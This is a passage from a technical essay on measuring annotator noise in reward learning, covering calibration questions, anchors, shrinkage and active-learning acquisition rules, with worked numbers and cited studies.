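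Lapses further increase the number of questions needed. If the lapse rate is 10% but the learner doesn't know it, the best split of 100 questions between moderate and very easy ones gives a standard error of 0.30, twice the ideal value. Reaching 0.20 with the same mixture takes about 220 questions. Few annotators will answer that many just to let the learner measure their noise.

### Calibration against ordinary questions

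The final aim is usually to estimate the reward, rather than β, as accurately as possible. When the number of answers is fixed, each calibration question takes the place of an ordinary one. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) works out the best balance between the two kinds of question for a related problem in which annotators estimate numbers, such as prices.

Each annotator answers ℓ questions, of which k are control questions with known answers and ℓ − k are target questions whose answers the researchers want to find. An answer equals the true value plus the annotator's personal bias plus random noise with variance σ². The two-stage method first estimates each annotator's bias from the control questions alone. It then subtracts this estimate from the annotator's target answers and averages the corrected answers to each target question.

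A corrected answer contains the annotator's random noise, with variance σ², and the error in the estimated bias, with variance σ²/k. Averaging over the r annotators who answered a target gives a mean squared error of (σ²/r)(1 + 1/k). For other kinds of annotator the formula becomes

(σ²/r)(1 + a/k),

where σ² now stands for a typical noise level. The constant a is 1 if only the biases are unknown, 2 if annotators have no bias but unknown noise variances, and 3 if both are unknown. The results for a = 2 and a = 3 are approximations for large r and k.

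More control questions leave fewer answers per target, because r is proportional to ℓ − k. The best k therefore minimises (1 + a/k)/(ℓ − k). Setting the derivative to zero gives k² + 2ak − aℓ = 0, and so

k = √(aℓ + a²) − a ≈ √(aℓ).

This is the square-root rule. For ℓ = 100 the exact formula gives the following numbers.

| Unknown | a | Best number of control questions | Value of the 100 answers |
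|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1 | 9 | 82 |
| Noise variance | 2 | 12 | 75 |
| Both | 3 | 15 | 71 |

The last column gives the number of target answers that would produce the same error if the researchers already knew everything about the annotators. Lacking that knowledge is equivalent to losing about 2k target answers. The annotator answers k control questions instead of target questions, and the remaining errors in the estimates have the same effect as losing another k target answers.

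The exact number of control questions matters little near the optimum. With a = 2, asking 6 or 24 instead of 12 raises the error by only about 7%, but asking 3 raises it by 30%. The best share of control questions falls as annotators answer more questions, from about a third for nine questions to 12% for 100 and 4% for 1,000.

People who post crowdsourcing tasks usually ignore this. They typically make a flat 10–30% of every worker's questions gold questions, according to *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* by Bragg, Mausam and Weld, which calls the policy arbitrary and wasteful. Under the formula with a = 2, a 10% share raises the error only slightly for a worker who answers 1,000 questions, but a 30% share raises it by about a third.

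### Using the ordinary answers as well

The two-stage method learns about annotators only from control questions. A joint method estimates the annotators and the targets together, from all the answers at once. For unknown biases, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler prove that the best number of control questions is then about

k ≈ ℓ/√(number of targets),

provided that there are as many annotators as targets and the questions are assigned at random. With ℓ = 100 and 400 targets, this is 5 instead of 9.

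The joint method needs fewer control questions because the ordinary answers already show how annotators differ from one another. If Ana's price estimates are usually 10% above Ben's for the same items, the learner can detect this without knowing any true price. It can't detect an error that everyone shares, because raising every bias and lowering every true value by the same amount leaves the answers unchanged. The control questions are needed only to estimate this shared error, and all the annotators' control answers help estimate it. As the number of targets grows without limit, one control question per annotator is enough.

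The β values of annotators who share a reward function are similar, since ordinary comparisons leave only their overall unit unknown.

The joint method depends on annotators answering some of the same questions. If two groups share no questions, each group needs its own control questions to set its level. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler show that the method is most accurate when shared questions link all the annotators closely, which random assignment usually achieves.

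### Prices, football and a wrong model

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler tested their formulas on two sets of real answers. In one, 155 undergraduates estimated the prices of 80 household items. In the other, 386 people predicted the winning margins of 245 American football games, with bookmakers' point spreads used as the correct answers. The researchers repeatedly divided the items at random into controls and targets, varied k, and measured the error on the targets.

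The predicted k was close to the best k for the football data. For prices, the best k was higher than predicted, but the error hardly changed with k, so using the predicted value increased it only slightly. The students guessing prices all tended to guess too low, so correcting for bias helped most. The football forecasters had no systematic bias but differed in how noisy they were, so giving the noisier ones less weight helped more. A model with both bias and variance worked best when each person answered many questions, but it could overfit when they answered few.

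The football forecasters are the closer parallel to annotators with different values of β. But a learner can't assume that its annotators are like the forecasters, and the joint method can fail badly if that assumption is wrong. In a simulation, the researchers gave the annotators biases that were positive on average, then fitted a model in which only their noise levels differed. The two-stage method still needed about √(2ℓ) control questions. The joint method needed almost half of all the questions to be controls, and even then its error was clearly larger than the two-stage method's.

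A likely reason is that the joint method treats agreement with the crowd as evidence of accuracy. When most people err in the same direction, it gives more weight to those who share the error. The same could happen in reward learning if most annotators favour longer answers regardless of quality. An annotator who judges the content would then look noisy. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler recommend a minimal number of control questions if the model fits well, and the two-stage method or a better model if it doesn't.

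### From numbers to comparisons

These theorems concern numerical answers, but a comparison has only two possible answers. In their published reply to NeurIPS reviewers, the researchers wrote that they expected the same scaling for discrete answers. They had already found that the two-stage method needs C√ℓ control questions in a standard discrete model, where C depends on the model's parameters.

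A rough calculation gives the constant a for β. Suppose many annotators answer comparisons that are close to a tie, and the learner weights each annotator's answers by the estimated β. If the proportional errors in these weights have variance v, the error in the estimated reward gaps, apart from their overall scale, grows by a factor of about 1 + v. With k calibration questions at the ideal gap, v is 1/(0.44k), or 2.3/k, so a = 2.3 and the best k for ℓ = 100 is about 13. If the learner uses a gap of 2.4 for everyone, the best k rises to 18 for annotators like Ana and 16 for those like Ben.

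The joint formula is harder to apply to active reward learning. It depends on the number of separate targets, but thousands of different comparisons can depend on the same few dozen weights in a reward model. It also assumes random assignment, whereas an active learner chooses its questions. Finally, it assumes that all annotators answer the same number of questions. One reviewer objected that most crowdworkers do only a few tasks. The researchers replied that they made this assumption for simplicity and that the results should extend to uneven workloads.

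Small samples are also riskier when answers are binary. With 13 questions at the ideal gap, an annotator has a 32% chance of making no mistakes, and the learner would then give that person infinite weight. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, found a milder version of this problem in experiments with 10 control questions per worker. They compared weighting workers' votes by the log odds of their estimated accuracy with weighting them by how far that accuracy exceeded chance. The log odds are the better choice if the accuracies are known exactly, but they did worse in some of the experiments because workers with perfect scores got too much influence, even after the researchers capped the weights. More control questions or a tighter cap improved the results.

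### Numbers used in practice

Li and Liu wanted to choose a small group of good workers, so they also corrected each worker's score for the uncertainty of a short test. For questions with two options, the score is

(2w − 1)² − 4w(1 − w)/(n − 1),

where w is the share of n control questions that the worker answered correctly. Someone who gets 6 of 10 right scores 0.04 − 0.11 = −0.07, and the method treats this worker as no more useful than a guesser. Someone who gets 27 of 45 right has the same accuracy but a positive score of 0.02. In simulations with 31 workers, accuracy improved as the researchers raised n from 3 to 45, and the correction mattered less.

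The test was repeated on general-knowledge questions, ambiguous terms in sentences and photographs of birds. With only 10 control questions, the method picked fewer than ten workers on average, and their combined answers were often as good as or better than those of a much larger group. Ten questions can therefore be enough to find good workers, although the standard error in log β is still at least 0.48.

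Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, looked for reliable people to rate summaries of documents. Of 200 crowdworkers, 26 passed a qualification test and took a longer one, with ten tasks of four summaries each. After seven tasks, the 95% interval for agreement between workers included zero, the level expected by chance. After eight tasks, or 32 ratings, it ran from 0.06 to 0.44. It therefore took at least 32 ratings to show that the workers weren't rating at random, which is a much lower standard than measuring how consistent each worker is.

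Twelve workers completed all ten tasks. Those who took part in a later test agreed with one another far more than unscreened workers did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 against 0.08). But their ratings barely correlated with experts' ratings (0.03), though the interval around this figure was very wide. More questions of the same kind would not fix this, because workers can agree with one another and still be wrong.

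If the gaps were ideal, the numbers of golden questions that Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend would give a standard error of 0.28 with 30 questions and 0.15 with 100. But they ask for questions with nearly certain answers, which make the estimate much less precise. If an annotator gets each question right 99.9% of the time, 100 questions leave a standard error of 0.46, and nine in ten such annotators make no mistakes on them. The square-root rule gives about three control questions for a session of nine, the length used in their experiment, so their two were a reasonable share but far too few to estimate anyone's β.

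### When to stop

A learner can decide when to stop during calibration. After each answer, it can update β, add up the estimated information x²p(1 − p) from all the questions so far, and stop when one over the square root of the total falls below a target such as 0.20. An annotator whose questions have good gaps will finish after about 60, while another may need twice as many. The learner should also set a maximum, because unsuitable gaps could keep the session going for thousands of questions.

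Often the learner only needs to make a decision, such as whether an annotator is more like Ana or Ben. A sequential test does this by updating the odds after every answer. Suppose both are equally likely at first and every question has a gap of 2. Ana is right 98% of the time and Ben 73%, so a correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of Ana by 1.34 and a mistake divides them by 15.

If the learner stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction, it identifies Ana after ten correct answers in a row and Ben after two mistakes in the first ten answers. The test correctly classifies 83% of annotators like Ana and 80% of those like Ben within ten questions. The rest need more questions or are misclassified. In *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, Li, Chen and colleagues use a test from the same family to decide which worker to ask next about a binary label and when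 to stop asking.

Such a test is fast because Ana and Ben are so different. Recognising someone who guesses takes longer when the alternative is an unknown level of ability. In Chopin and colleagues' simulations, the best methods wrongly assigned a measurable threshold to a random responder about 4% of the time after 60 trials, 1% after 90 and 0.15% after 120. These figures are for a flexible model that allows performance to get worse again at high stimulus strengths. With a simpler model that ruled this out, the same methods missed almost no random responders after only 60 trials.

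An overestimate of β can also end the session too early, because the learner will underestimate its uncertainty about the reward. *A Hearing-Model-Based Active-Learning Test for the Determination of Dead Regions* describes this risk in an adaptive hearing test. Some listeners gave no contradictory answers in 30 trials, so the data put no lower limit on their noise. The paper proposes assuming a fixed noise level for the first few adaptive trials, then using the estimated level with a minimum. In reward learning, this would mean starting with a typical β and capping later estimates.

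### At the start or throughout

If β stays constant, the timing of the calibration questions doesn't affect the precision of the final estimate. But asking them at the start lets the learner use β when choosing every later question, and reject unsuitable annotators before paying them for real work. Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves describe qualification tests and gold questions hidden among ordinary ones, and advise that a qualification test should cover the different kinds of question in the task.

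The disadvantage of asking all the calibration questions first is that some annotators leave early. Of the 26 workers who qualified for Zhang and colleagues' longer test, only 19 completed any of its ten tasks. If an annotator gives up after 20 questions and the first 13 were for calibration, the learner has only seven answers about the reward. Spreading the calibration questions out avoids this, and also samples the annotator's effort later in the session. The learner can still use a later estimate of β to reweight earlier answers, but it can't change which questions it has already asked.

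For a session of 100 questions, a reasonable compromise is to ask about five calibration questions at the start, with a range of gaps, and another eight at irregular intervals. The first five can reveal an annotator who is guessing or show that the gaps are far too wide, and the later ones refine the estimate of β. But 13 questions are too few to track changes in β during the session. If the learner compared estimates from the first and second halves, β would have to change about fivefold before it could distinguish the change from chance. With 100 calibration questions in a much longer session, a change of 80% would be enough.

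## Estimating noise and reward together

A learner can fit the reward weights and every annotator's β at once, using ordinary comparisons and calibration questions together. The joint likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the answers:

L(θ, β₁, …, β_m) = ∏_a [ ∏_ordinary σ(±β_a θ·δ) × ∏_anchors σ(±β_a Δ) ].

Here a indexes the m annotators. The signs in the ordinary comparisons depend on the annotator's choice, as before. In the anchors, whose gap Δ the learner knows, the sign is plus for a correct answer and minus for a mistake. Replacing each σ with (1 − λ_a)σ + λ_a/2 allows for carelessness.

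The learner needs a normalisation only if there are no anchors, because β_a always multiplies θ in ordinary comparisons but multiplies a known number in the anchors.

### Alternating maximisation

If every β were known, logistic regression could estimate θ after multiplying each feature difference by the annotator's β. If θ were known, a logistic regression with one unknown could estimate each β. Alternating maximisation starts from a guess, such as β = 1 for every annotator, and repeats these two steps until the estimates converge. It produces a single estimate of θ and of each β. No step lowers the likelihood, but the procedure can still converge to estimates that don't maximise it.

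In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) study this problem when β depends on annotator characteristics such as age. They prove that each step on its own has no false optima, but the joint problem might have them. Their version takes small gradient steps instead of solving each regression fully, and they prove that it converges if it starts close enough to the true values and the reward and noise parameters affect each other only weakly. The starting condition can't be checked, because the true values are unknown.

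The procedure can get stuck at the wrong solution. For example, suppose the reward has a single weight, on length, and all pairs differ equally in length. Ana picks the longer answer in 80 of 100 comparisons. Finn has misread the instructions and picks the answer he thinks is worse, so he chooses the longer one in only 30 of 100. If β can't be negative, the likelihood has two peaks. The first has a positive weight on length and β = 0 for Finn, meaning he guesses at random, while the second has a negative weight and β = 0 for Ana. The data are about 60,000 times as probable at the first peak, but the procedure will stay at the second if it starts with a negative weight. Starting from several points and keeping the best result avoids this.

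Allowing negative values of β lets the model describe both people but doesn't identify which of them is reversed, because changing the sign of θ and of every β leaves all the probabilities the same. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combines ratings from several AI judges and keeps every judge's reliability positive. If the fitted qualities correlate negatively with the average rating, the software reverses them, which assumes that most judges are not reversed. A few anchors can identify the reversed person without this assumption, because Finn will usually pick the item known to be worse.

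An annotator with no errors causes a different problem, because the best-fitting β is infinite. In the next step, this person's answers become hard constraints on θ, so the new θ agrees with all of them and seems to confirm the perfect record. This is most likely early in a session. If there are no more answers than weights, and the pairs differ in independent ways, some θ fits every answer and all the annotators look perfect. Ahn keeps the estimates from growing without limit by capping each reliability at 20 and penalising large values.

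### A posterior over both

A Bayesian learner can keep a joint belief over θ and every β. In the earlier example with two hypotheses about completeness and brevity, the annotator's β could be either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. The annotator sees three similar pairs and picks the long answer twice, then the short one. The learner then poses an anchor comparison with a gap of 1.

| Answers so far | Probability that users want completeness | Probability that β = 2 |
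|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Long, long | 88% | 60% |
| Long, long, short | 70% | 31% |
| The same, then a correct anchor | 72% | 39% |
| The same, then a wrong anchor | 65% | 12% |

Even if the anchor concerns something unrelated, such as arithmetic, it changes the learner's belief about completeness because it changes how much weight the learner should give the three earlier answers.

With a few weights, the learner can store these probabilities on a grid. For any fixed θ, the annotators' values of β are independent if their priors are, so the learner can process the annotators one at a time. Three weights with 20 possible values each give 8,000 combinations. Fifty annotators with 20 possible values of β then require 8 million entries, which are easy to store. But ten weights would give about 10 trillion combinations before counting any annotators.

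For larger problems, the learner can keep a few thousand randomly drawn combinations of θ and β, called particles, and reweight them after each answer. Eventually a few particles hold nearly all the weight, and the learner has to replace the others with slightly altered copies of those few. Without anchors, particles with the same products of β and θ gain and lose weight together, so the learner can't use the answers to distinguish between them.

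As a compromise, Ahn's AGORA computes a posterior for each item's quality but only a single best estimate of each judge's reliability. It computes the posterior on a grid of 150 points, then draws 300 samples per item to account for correlations between kinds of quality. Averaging over the possible qualities reduces the risk of calling a judge accurate merely because the quality estimates were fitted to that judge's answers.

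A posterior estimate of β can't be infinite, but after a perfect score it depends heavily on the prior. Suppose an annotator correctly answers ten anchors, each with a gap of 1, and the prior gives equal weight to β values of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The posterior mean is 3.4. Adding 8 to the prior, again with equal weights, raises it to 5.5. The learner also can't detect a reversed annotator unless the prior includes negative values of β.

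### Pulling annotators towards the group

A hierarchical model takes the prior from the other annotators. It assumes that log β follows a normal distribution across people, with a mean m and a variance τ² that the learner estimates from everyone's answers. If an annotator's own estimate of log β has sampling variance V, the combined estimate is approximately

ω × (own estimate) + (1 − ω) × m, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

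This is called shrinkage. Suppose the typical β is 1, τ is 0.5, and the calibration questions have the ideal gap. An annotator whose own answers suggest β = 2 then gets the following estimates.

| Calibration questions | Weight on own estimate | Combined estimate of β |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 1.89 |

The formula needs a finite estimate, which the answers of an annotator with no errors don't provide. In that case, the learner can multiply the full likelihood by the prior instead. With the same prior, after ten correct answers at a gap of 2.4, the most probable log β corresponds to β = 1.35.

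Shrinkage works badly for people who don't belong to the group. Someone who guesses and gets 10 of 20 such questions right would receive an estimate of β = 0.38 instead of zero. A normal distribution for log β also excludes reversed annotators like Finn, so the learner needs a separate category for them. A simple estimate of τ² subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the individual estimates. With few annotators the result may be negative, and the usual remedy of setting it to zero treats everyone as equally consistent.

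Estimating a separate β for each annotator may improve the reward only slightly. Ahn compared an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with one that gave each AI judge its own β and a fixed normal prior on log β. Across three datasets, each at two sizes, the rank correlation with human ratings rose by 0.001 to 0.015 in five cases and fell by 0.010 in the sixth. These judges were language models, and human annotators may differ more from one another.

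*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) also pools annotations, learning one temperature for each group of annotations that reflect similar values, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The learned reward also depends on the group, so a group's temperature may partly reflect the strength of its preferences.

### How anchors fix the scale of the reward

Anchors help to estimate the reward's scale, even though they measure only β. Let s be the logarithm of the reward's overall scale and b the logarithm of one annotator's β. Ordinary comparisons depend only on the sum s + b. Let B be their information about this sum, after allowing for uncertainty about the relative sizes of the weights, and let A be the anchors' information about b. The Fisher information matrix for s and b is

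[ B, B ; B, A + B ].

To find the information about s when b is also unknown, subtract the part that b could explain:

B − B² / (A + B) = AB / (A + B).

The learner estimates s by subtracting an estimate of b from an estimate of s + b, so the two errors add up and the variance of s is 1/A + 1/B. Without anchors, A is zero and the scale remains unknown, however many ordinary comparisons the annotator answers. If all the ordinary comparisons are close to ties, B is almost zero and adding anchors doesn't help either.

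Suppose every ordinary comparison has βΔ = 1, which gives 0.20 units of information, and every anchor has the ideal gap, which gives 0.44.

| Ordinary comparisons | Anchors | A | B | AB/(A + B) | Standard error of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 19.7 | 0 | infinite |
| 100 | 10 | 4.4 | 19.7 | 3.6 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 10 | 4.4 | 39.3 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 20 | 8.8 | 19.7 | 6.1 | 0.41 |

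With 100 ordinary comparisons and 10 anchors, the estimated scale is typically off by a factor of about 1.7. Adding 10 anchors reduces the error far more than adding 100 ordinary comparisons. With only 10 anchors, even unlimited ordinary comparisons would leave a standard error of 0.48.

If only the scale mattered, the best split of 110 questions would be about 44 anchors and 66 ordinary comparisons, with a standard error of 0.36. Most learners should use fewer anchors because they also need to estimate the relative sizes of the weights.

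A hierarchical prior adds 1/τ² to A, or 4 units when τ = 0.5. But the learner needs the typical β in the same units as the reward, so at least one annotator in the group must have answered anchors.

### How annotators calibrate one another

If several annotators share a reward function, their contributions to the precision of s add up:

Σ_a A_a B_a / (A_a + B_a).

An annotator who has answered no anchors adds nothing to this sum but still benefits from the others' anchors. Suppose Ana answers 20 anchors and 100 ordinary comparisons, as in the last row of the table. Ben answers 100 ordinary comparisons and no anchors, and the gaps in his comparisons are wide enough to give βΔ = 1. Ana's answers give the scale of the reward, and dividing Ben's fitted weights by that scale gives his β. The standard error of log β is 0.46 for Ben and 0.34 for Ana.

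When there are many annotators, spreading the anchors among them works better. With ten annotators who each answer 100 such comparisons, the standard error of the scale is 0.41 if one person gets all 20 anchors and 0.34 if each person gets two. Spreading the anchors also limits the damage if one person misunderstands them.

As with the price estimates, this works only if the annotators' questions overlap. Suppose Ana compares only medical answers and Ben only legal ones, and the two topics have separate weights. The learner could double all the legal weights and halve Ben's β without changing any probability, so Ana's anchors wouldn't help estimate Ben's β. Having both annotators compare the same pairs or giving Ben some anchors would fix this.

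Carla could also link them by answering both kinds of question, but a few answers provide little information. If she answers ten comparisons on each topic with βΔ = 1, the legal scale has a standard error of 1.09, so it is typically off by a factor of three. With 50 on each topic, the standard error is 0.61. This assumes Carla is equally consistent on both topics. If she knows much more about medicine than law, her lower consistency on legal questions will look like smaller legal rewards.

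Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*. They prove that comparisons determine the scores of the compared models up to a constant shift, and the judges' values of β up to a common scale. Their theorem assumes that any judge may compare any pair, although a chain of overlapping questions like Carla's can be enough. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that estimates may become unstable when few comparisons connect the items. An active learner that assigns each annotator to one topic could cause this problem without detecting it.

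### Shrinkage on PRISM

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies shrinkage to the 0–100 ratings in PRISM. The reward model is a language model fine-tuned on everyone's preferences, and PEBS leaves it unchanged. For each annotator, PEBS fits a line from the model's reward to that person's ratings, then pulls the line's slope and offset towards the group averages using the formula for ω. The method is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the data.

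Raj tested the lines on held-out ratings from the same 1,394 annotators. The table gives the typical error in points.

| Method | Error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| Separate lines | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Shrinkage helped most when data were scarce. It beat the single line once there were five ratings per annotator, while separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 to match the single line. But at around three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the single line. One annotator had a slightly negative slope even after shrinkage, which would mean that the annotator gave lower scores to answers the model scores higher.

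These results provide little evidence about β. If everyone's ratings scatter equally around their line, converting two ratings into a comparison cancels the offset, and the slope plays the role of β. But shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. Raj also finds that the differences in slope on PRISM mostly reflect what people value rather than how noisily they rate. On MultiPref, whose five-point preference ratings are closer to ordinary comparisons, the gain was only 0.5%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%.

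The fitted lines predict the held-out ratings. Those ratings had no known right answers, so they don't test whether PEBS correctly identifies the more consistent annotators.

### Reliability in an emotion benchmark

*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) estimates annotator reliability together with scores for the emotions in videos. Annotators made 35,639 comparisons, each time choosing which of two videos ranked higher on one scale or marking them as similar. One such scale was how positive the emotion was. To set the unit for the scores, the researchers used 383 other videos that 15 people had already rated directly from 1 to 9.

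Half the comparisons paired videos with uncertain and similar scores, 30% paired a new video with a rated one, and 20% paired videos with very different scores. The researchers tested this mixture with AI judges instead of people. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.73 using only uncertain pairs, 0.68 after adding pairs with rated videos, and 0.76 with all three kinds. This suggests that pairing new videos with rated ones works better when other comparisons connect the videos, though the differences are small and come from a single scale.

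The model gives each annotator a reliability η. With probability η, the answer follows a logistic choice model with a margin for ties, and otherwise the annotator picks one of the three options at random, so η equals 1 − λ. The researchers find the most probable values of the scores, the tie margin and every η together. The prior on η is Beta(10, 2), which has a mean of 0.83 and a peak at 0.9.

This prior prevents extreme estimates for people with few answers, but it also makes the estimated η fall slowly for someone who is guessing. Suppose someone guesses on comparisons so easy that an attentive person would always get them right. After 30 questions with ten correct answers, the most probable η is still 0.39. After 300 questions with the same share correct, it is 0.13.

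The model has no separate β, which in effect fixes β at 1 on the nine-point scale for every attentive annotator. Someone who is careful but imprecise will therefore get a low η, as will someone who is often distracted. The rated videos also fix the unit of the scores, so the scale can't be adjusted if attentive people are more consistent than β = 1 implies. The model would then tend to spread the new videos' scores too far apart.

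To check the method, Gao and colleagues hid the scores of about 95% of the rated videos on one scale and estimated them from new human comparisons. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.91 and a linear correlation of 0.90 with the original ratings. This is good evidence that the order is right, but neither correlation would change if the gaps between estimates were all too large by the same factor. The check also doesn't test η, which the researchers describe as a model estimate "rather than an independent empirical accuracy measure".

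The researchers could test η directly by holding back some comparisons between two rated videos and using each annotator's η to predict how often they answer correctly. If 100 annotators each answered ten such questions with about 88% accuracy, the standard error of the overall accuracy would be about one percentage point. The researchers could then group annotators by η and check whether those with higher estimates answer more accurately.

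## How uncertainty about noise changes the choice of comparison

The best comparison to ask next depends on β, so uncertainty about β makes it harder to choose. In the earlier example with one unknown feature, the narrow question was best for Ana and the wide one for Ben. If a new annotator is equally likely to resemble either of them, the narrow question gives 0.24 units of Fisher information on average and the wide one 0.22. These averages are nearly equal, and both are little more than half of the 0.42 the learner could get if the annotator's β were known.

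### Three acquisition rules

Write I(θ; y) for the expected information gain about θ from an answer y. A learner can deal with an uncertain β in three ways:

- **Fixed rule:** choose one value β̂ and score I(θ; y | β = β̂).
- **Joint rule:** score information about both unknowns, I(θ, β; y).
- **Marginal rule:** score only information about θ, I(θ; y), after averaging the answer probabilities over the possible values of β.

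The joint score is the marginal score plus a term for noise:

I(θ, β; y) = I(θ; y) + I(β; y | θ).

The extra term is what the answer would reveal about β to someone who already knew θ.

Suppose the learner knows that the rewards of two answers differ by 2, but not which answer is better. The annotator's β is either 3 or 0.3, with equal probability. With β = 3, the annotator picks the better answer 99.8% of the time, and with β = 0.3, 64.6% of the time. The average is 82.2%, so the learner should be 82.2% confident that the annotator's choice is the better answer, a gain of 0.32 bits.

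If the learner knew β, it would gain 0.98 bits from the careful annotator and 0.06 from the noisy one, or 0.52 on average. Without knowing β, it gains 0.20 bits less on average. It loses the same amount on every new pair of this kind, because both choices are equally likely beforehand whatever β is, so the learner cannot tell from the answers alone how noisy the annotator is.

Replacing the two possible values with their average, 1.65, does not solve the problem. The learner would expect to gain 0.78 bits from the question and would be 96% confident after one answer, when only 82% confidence is justified.

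The table gives the score of three questions in bits. The fixed rule assumes β = 1.

| Question | Fixed rule | Joint rule | Marginal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pair, gap of 2, better answer unknown | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| New pair, gap of 0.5, better answer unknown | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Anchor, gap of 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The joint rule scores the first question at 0.52 bits, but 0.20 of those bits are about β, and the learner can use them only if it later finds out which answer was better.

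Recent methods still use a single noise level. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) aim to correctly predict the preferred answer for every pair in a pool. They argue that a learner should consider where its confidence interval for a reward gap lies as well as how wide it is. An interval from 0.5 to 4.5 already shows which answer is better, while one from −0.3 to 0.5 doesn't, although it is much narrower. Their design divides the uncertainty about each gap by the gap's size, which directs questions towards near-ties.

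This approach works as intended with one annotator because the fitted rewards absorb β, but with several annotators, differences in β matter most on near-ties. On a pair with a gap of 0.2, Ana's expected accuracy is two standard errors above chance after about 100 answers, while Ben's takes about 1,600. As noted earlier, near-ties also provide almost no information about β.

### Why a one-step learner doesn't calibrate

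Most active learners look only one step ahead and pick the question whose next answer scores highest. If such a learner cares only about θ, it has no reason to begin with an anchor. The probability of a correct answer to an anchor with gap Δ is

P(correct | θ) = ∫ σ(βΔ) p(β | θ) dβ.

If the learner's beliefs about θ and β are independent, then p(β | θ) = p(β), and the probability of each answer to the anchor is the same for every θ. The answer therefore can't change the learner's belief about θ, so the anchor's marginal score is zero.

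Ordinary answers link the two beliefs. In the example, suppose the annotator has picked one of the two answers, leaving the learner 82% confident that it is better. If the annotator then got an anchor right, the learner's confidence would rise to 86%, and if the annotator got the anchor wrong, that confidence would fall to 65%. The anchor is now worth 0.03 bits, but a new pair with a gap of 2 is still worth 0.32 bits, so the learner asks about the new pair.

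The calculation changes if the learner will ask this annotator about many such pairs and make a separate decision about each. Starting with one anchor raises the expected information per later question from 0.32 to 0.35 bits. The anchor replaces an ordinary question, but the gain makes up for the lost information after 12 more questions. The table shows the effect of starting with different numbers of anchors in a session of 100 questions.

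| Anchors asked first | Bits per later question | Total bits about the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 35 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 45 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 41 |

Ten anchors increase the total by about 40%. Ten is close to the 13 calibration questions that the square-root rule gave for a session of the same length, although the two calculations rest on different assumptions.

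The totals add up the information about each pair separately. A learner that scored its uncertainty about all the pairs jointly would reach a different conclusion, because β contributes only one bit of uncertainty to the whole set, however many pairs it affects. Anchors could therefore never add more than one bit in total. If the learner will use many unknowns one at a time, expected information gain about all of them jointly can undervalue calibration, even with perfect look-ahead.

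Full look-ahead also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 candidate questions and two possible answers to each, looking two steps ahead requires scoring about two million combinations, and each further step multiplies this by 2,000. A learner can avoid this computation by reserving a fixed quota of questions for calibration and using the marginal rule for the rest. It can also use the joint rule, which gives anchors a positive score from the start.

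### When the joint rule spends too much on noise

The joint rule gives a bit of information about β the same weight as a bit about θ. In the table of scores, the anchor gets 0.20 bits and the new pair with a gap of 0.5 gets 0.16, so a learner using the joint rule would ask the anchor. It would choose the anchor even if the annotator were only going to answer one question, in which case knowing β would be useless.

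Prins's 2013 psi-marginal method for vision experiments avoids this by using the marginal rule. It keeps the lapse rate in the model but normally scores each stimulus only by the information it provides about the observer's threshold and slope. Fitting the lapse rate only after the experiment is no substitute, because if the adaptive method ignored the lapse rate when choosing stimuli, it remains uncertain enough to make the threshold and slope uncertain too.

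In a further simulation, Prins averaged over the slope as well, so that the method chose stimuli only to estimate the threshold. It placed the stimuli differently, and estimated the threshold more precisely and the slope less precisely.

Chopin and colleagues compared psi-marginal with Psi, an older method that scores the threshold and slope jointly. After 120 simulated trials, psi-marginal's threshold estimates were 1.6 times as precise as Psi's, and it needed only 60 trials to match Psi's precision at 120. In the more flexible version of the model, Psi also missed more than a fifth of random responders, far more than psi-marginal did. The comparison does not count the information Psi gained about the slope, but it is the relevant test when the slope is only a nuisance parameter.

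The marginal rule still needs a model that includes the right kinds of noise. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* (2018) found that adaptive selection fails if the model leaves out lapses that occur. With lapses in the model, adaptive selection sped up learning whether or not the observer lapsed. The paper recommends including them unless the researcher knows there are none, and checking by simulation that the extra parameters don't make the model too hard to fit.

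Psi-marginal does not fully solve the problem for reward learning, because it also looks only one step ahead. Vision experiments rarely contain a pure anchor, since a very easy stimulus usually provides information about the threshold or slope as well as the lapse rate, and so can score above zero. An arithmetic anchor given to someone who will later judge chatbot answers may provide no information about the reward, in which case it would score zero.

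### Crowd-BT and the weight on learning about annotators

A learner can also set the relative value of the two kinds of information directly. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, do this in Crowd-BT, an algorithm that ranks items from crowdworkers' comparisons. It gives each annotator k a number η_k, the probability that the annotator reports the true preference and does not flip it. If s_i and s_j are the rewards of two items, then

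P(k prefers i to j) = η_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_j − s_i).

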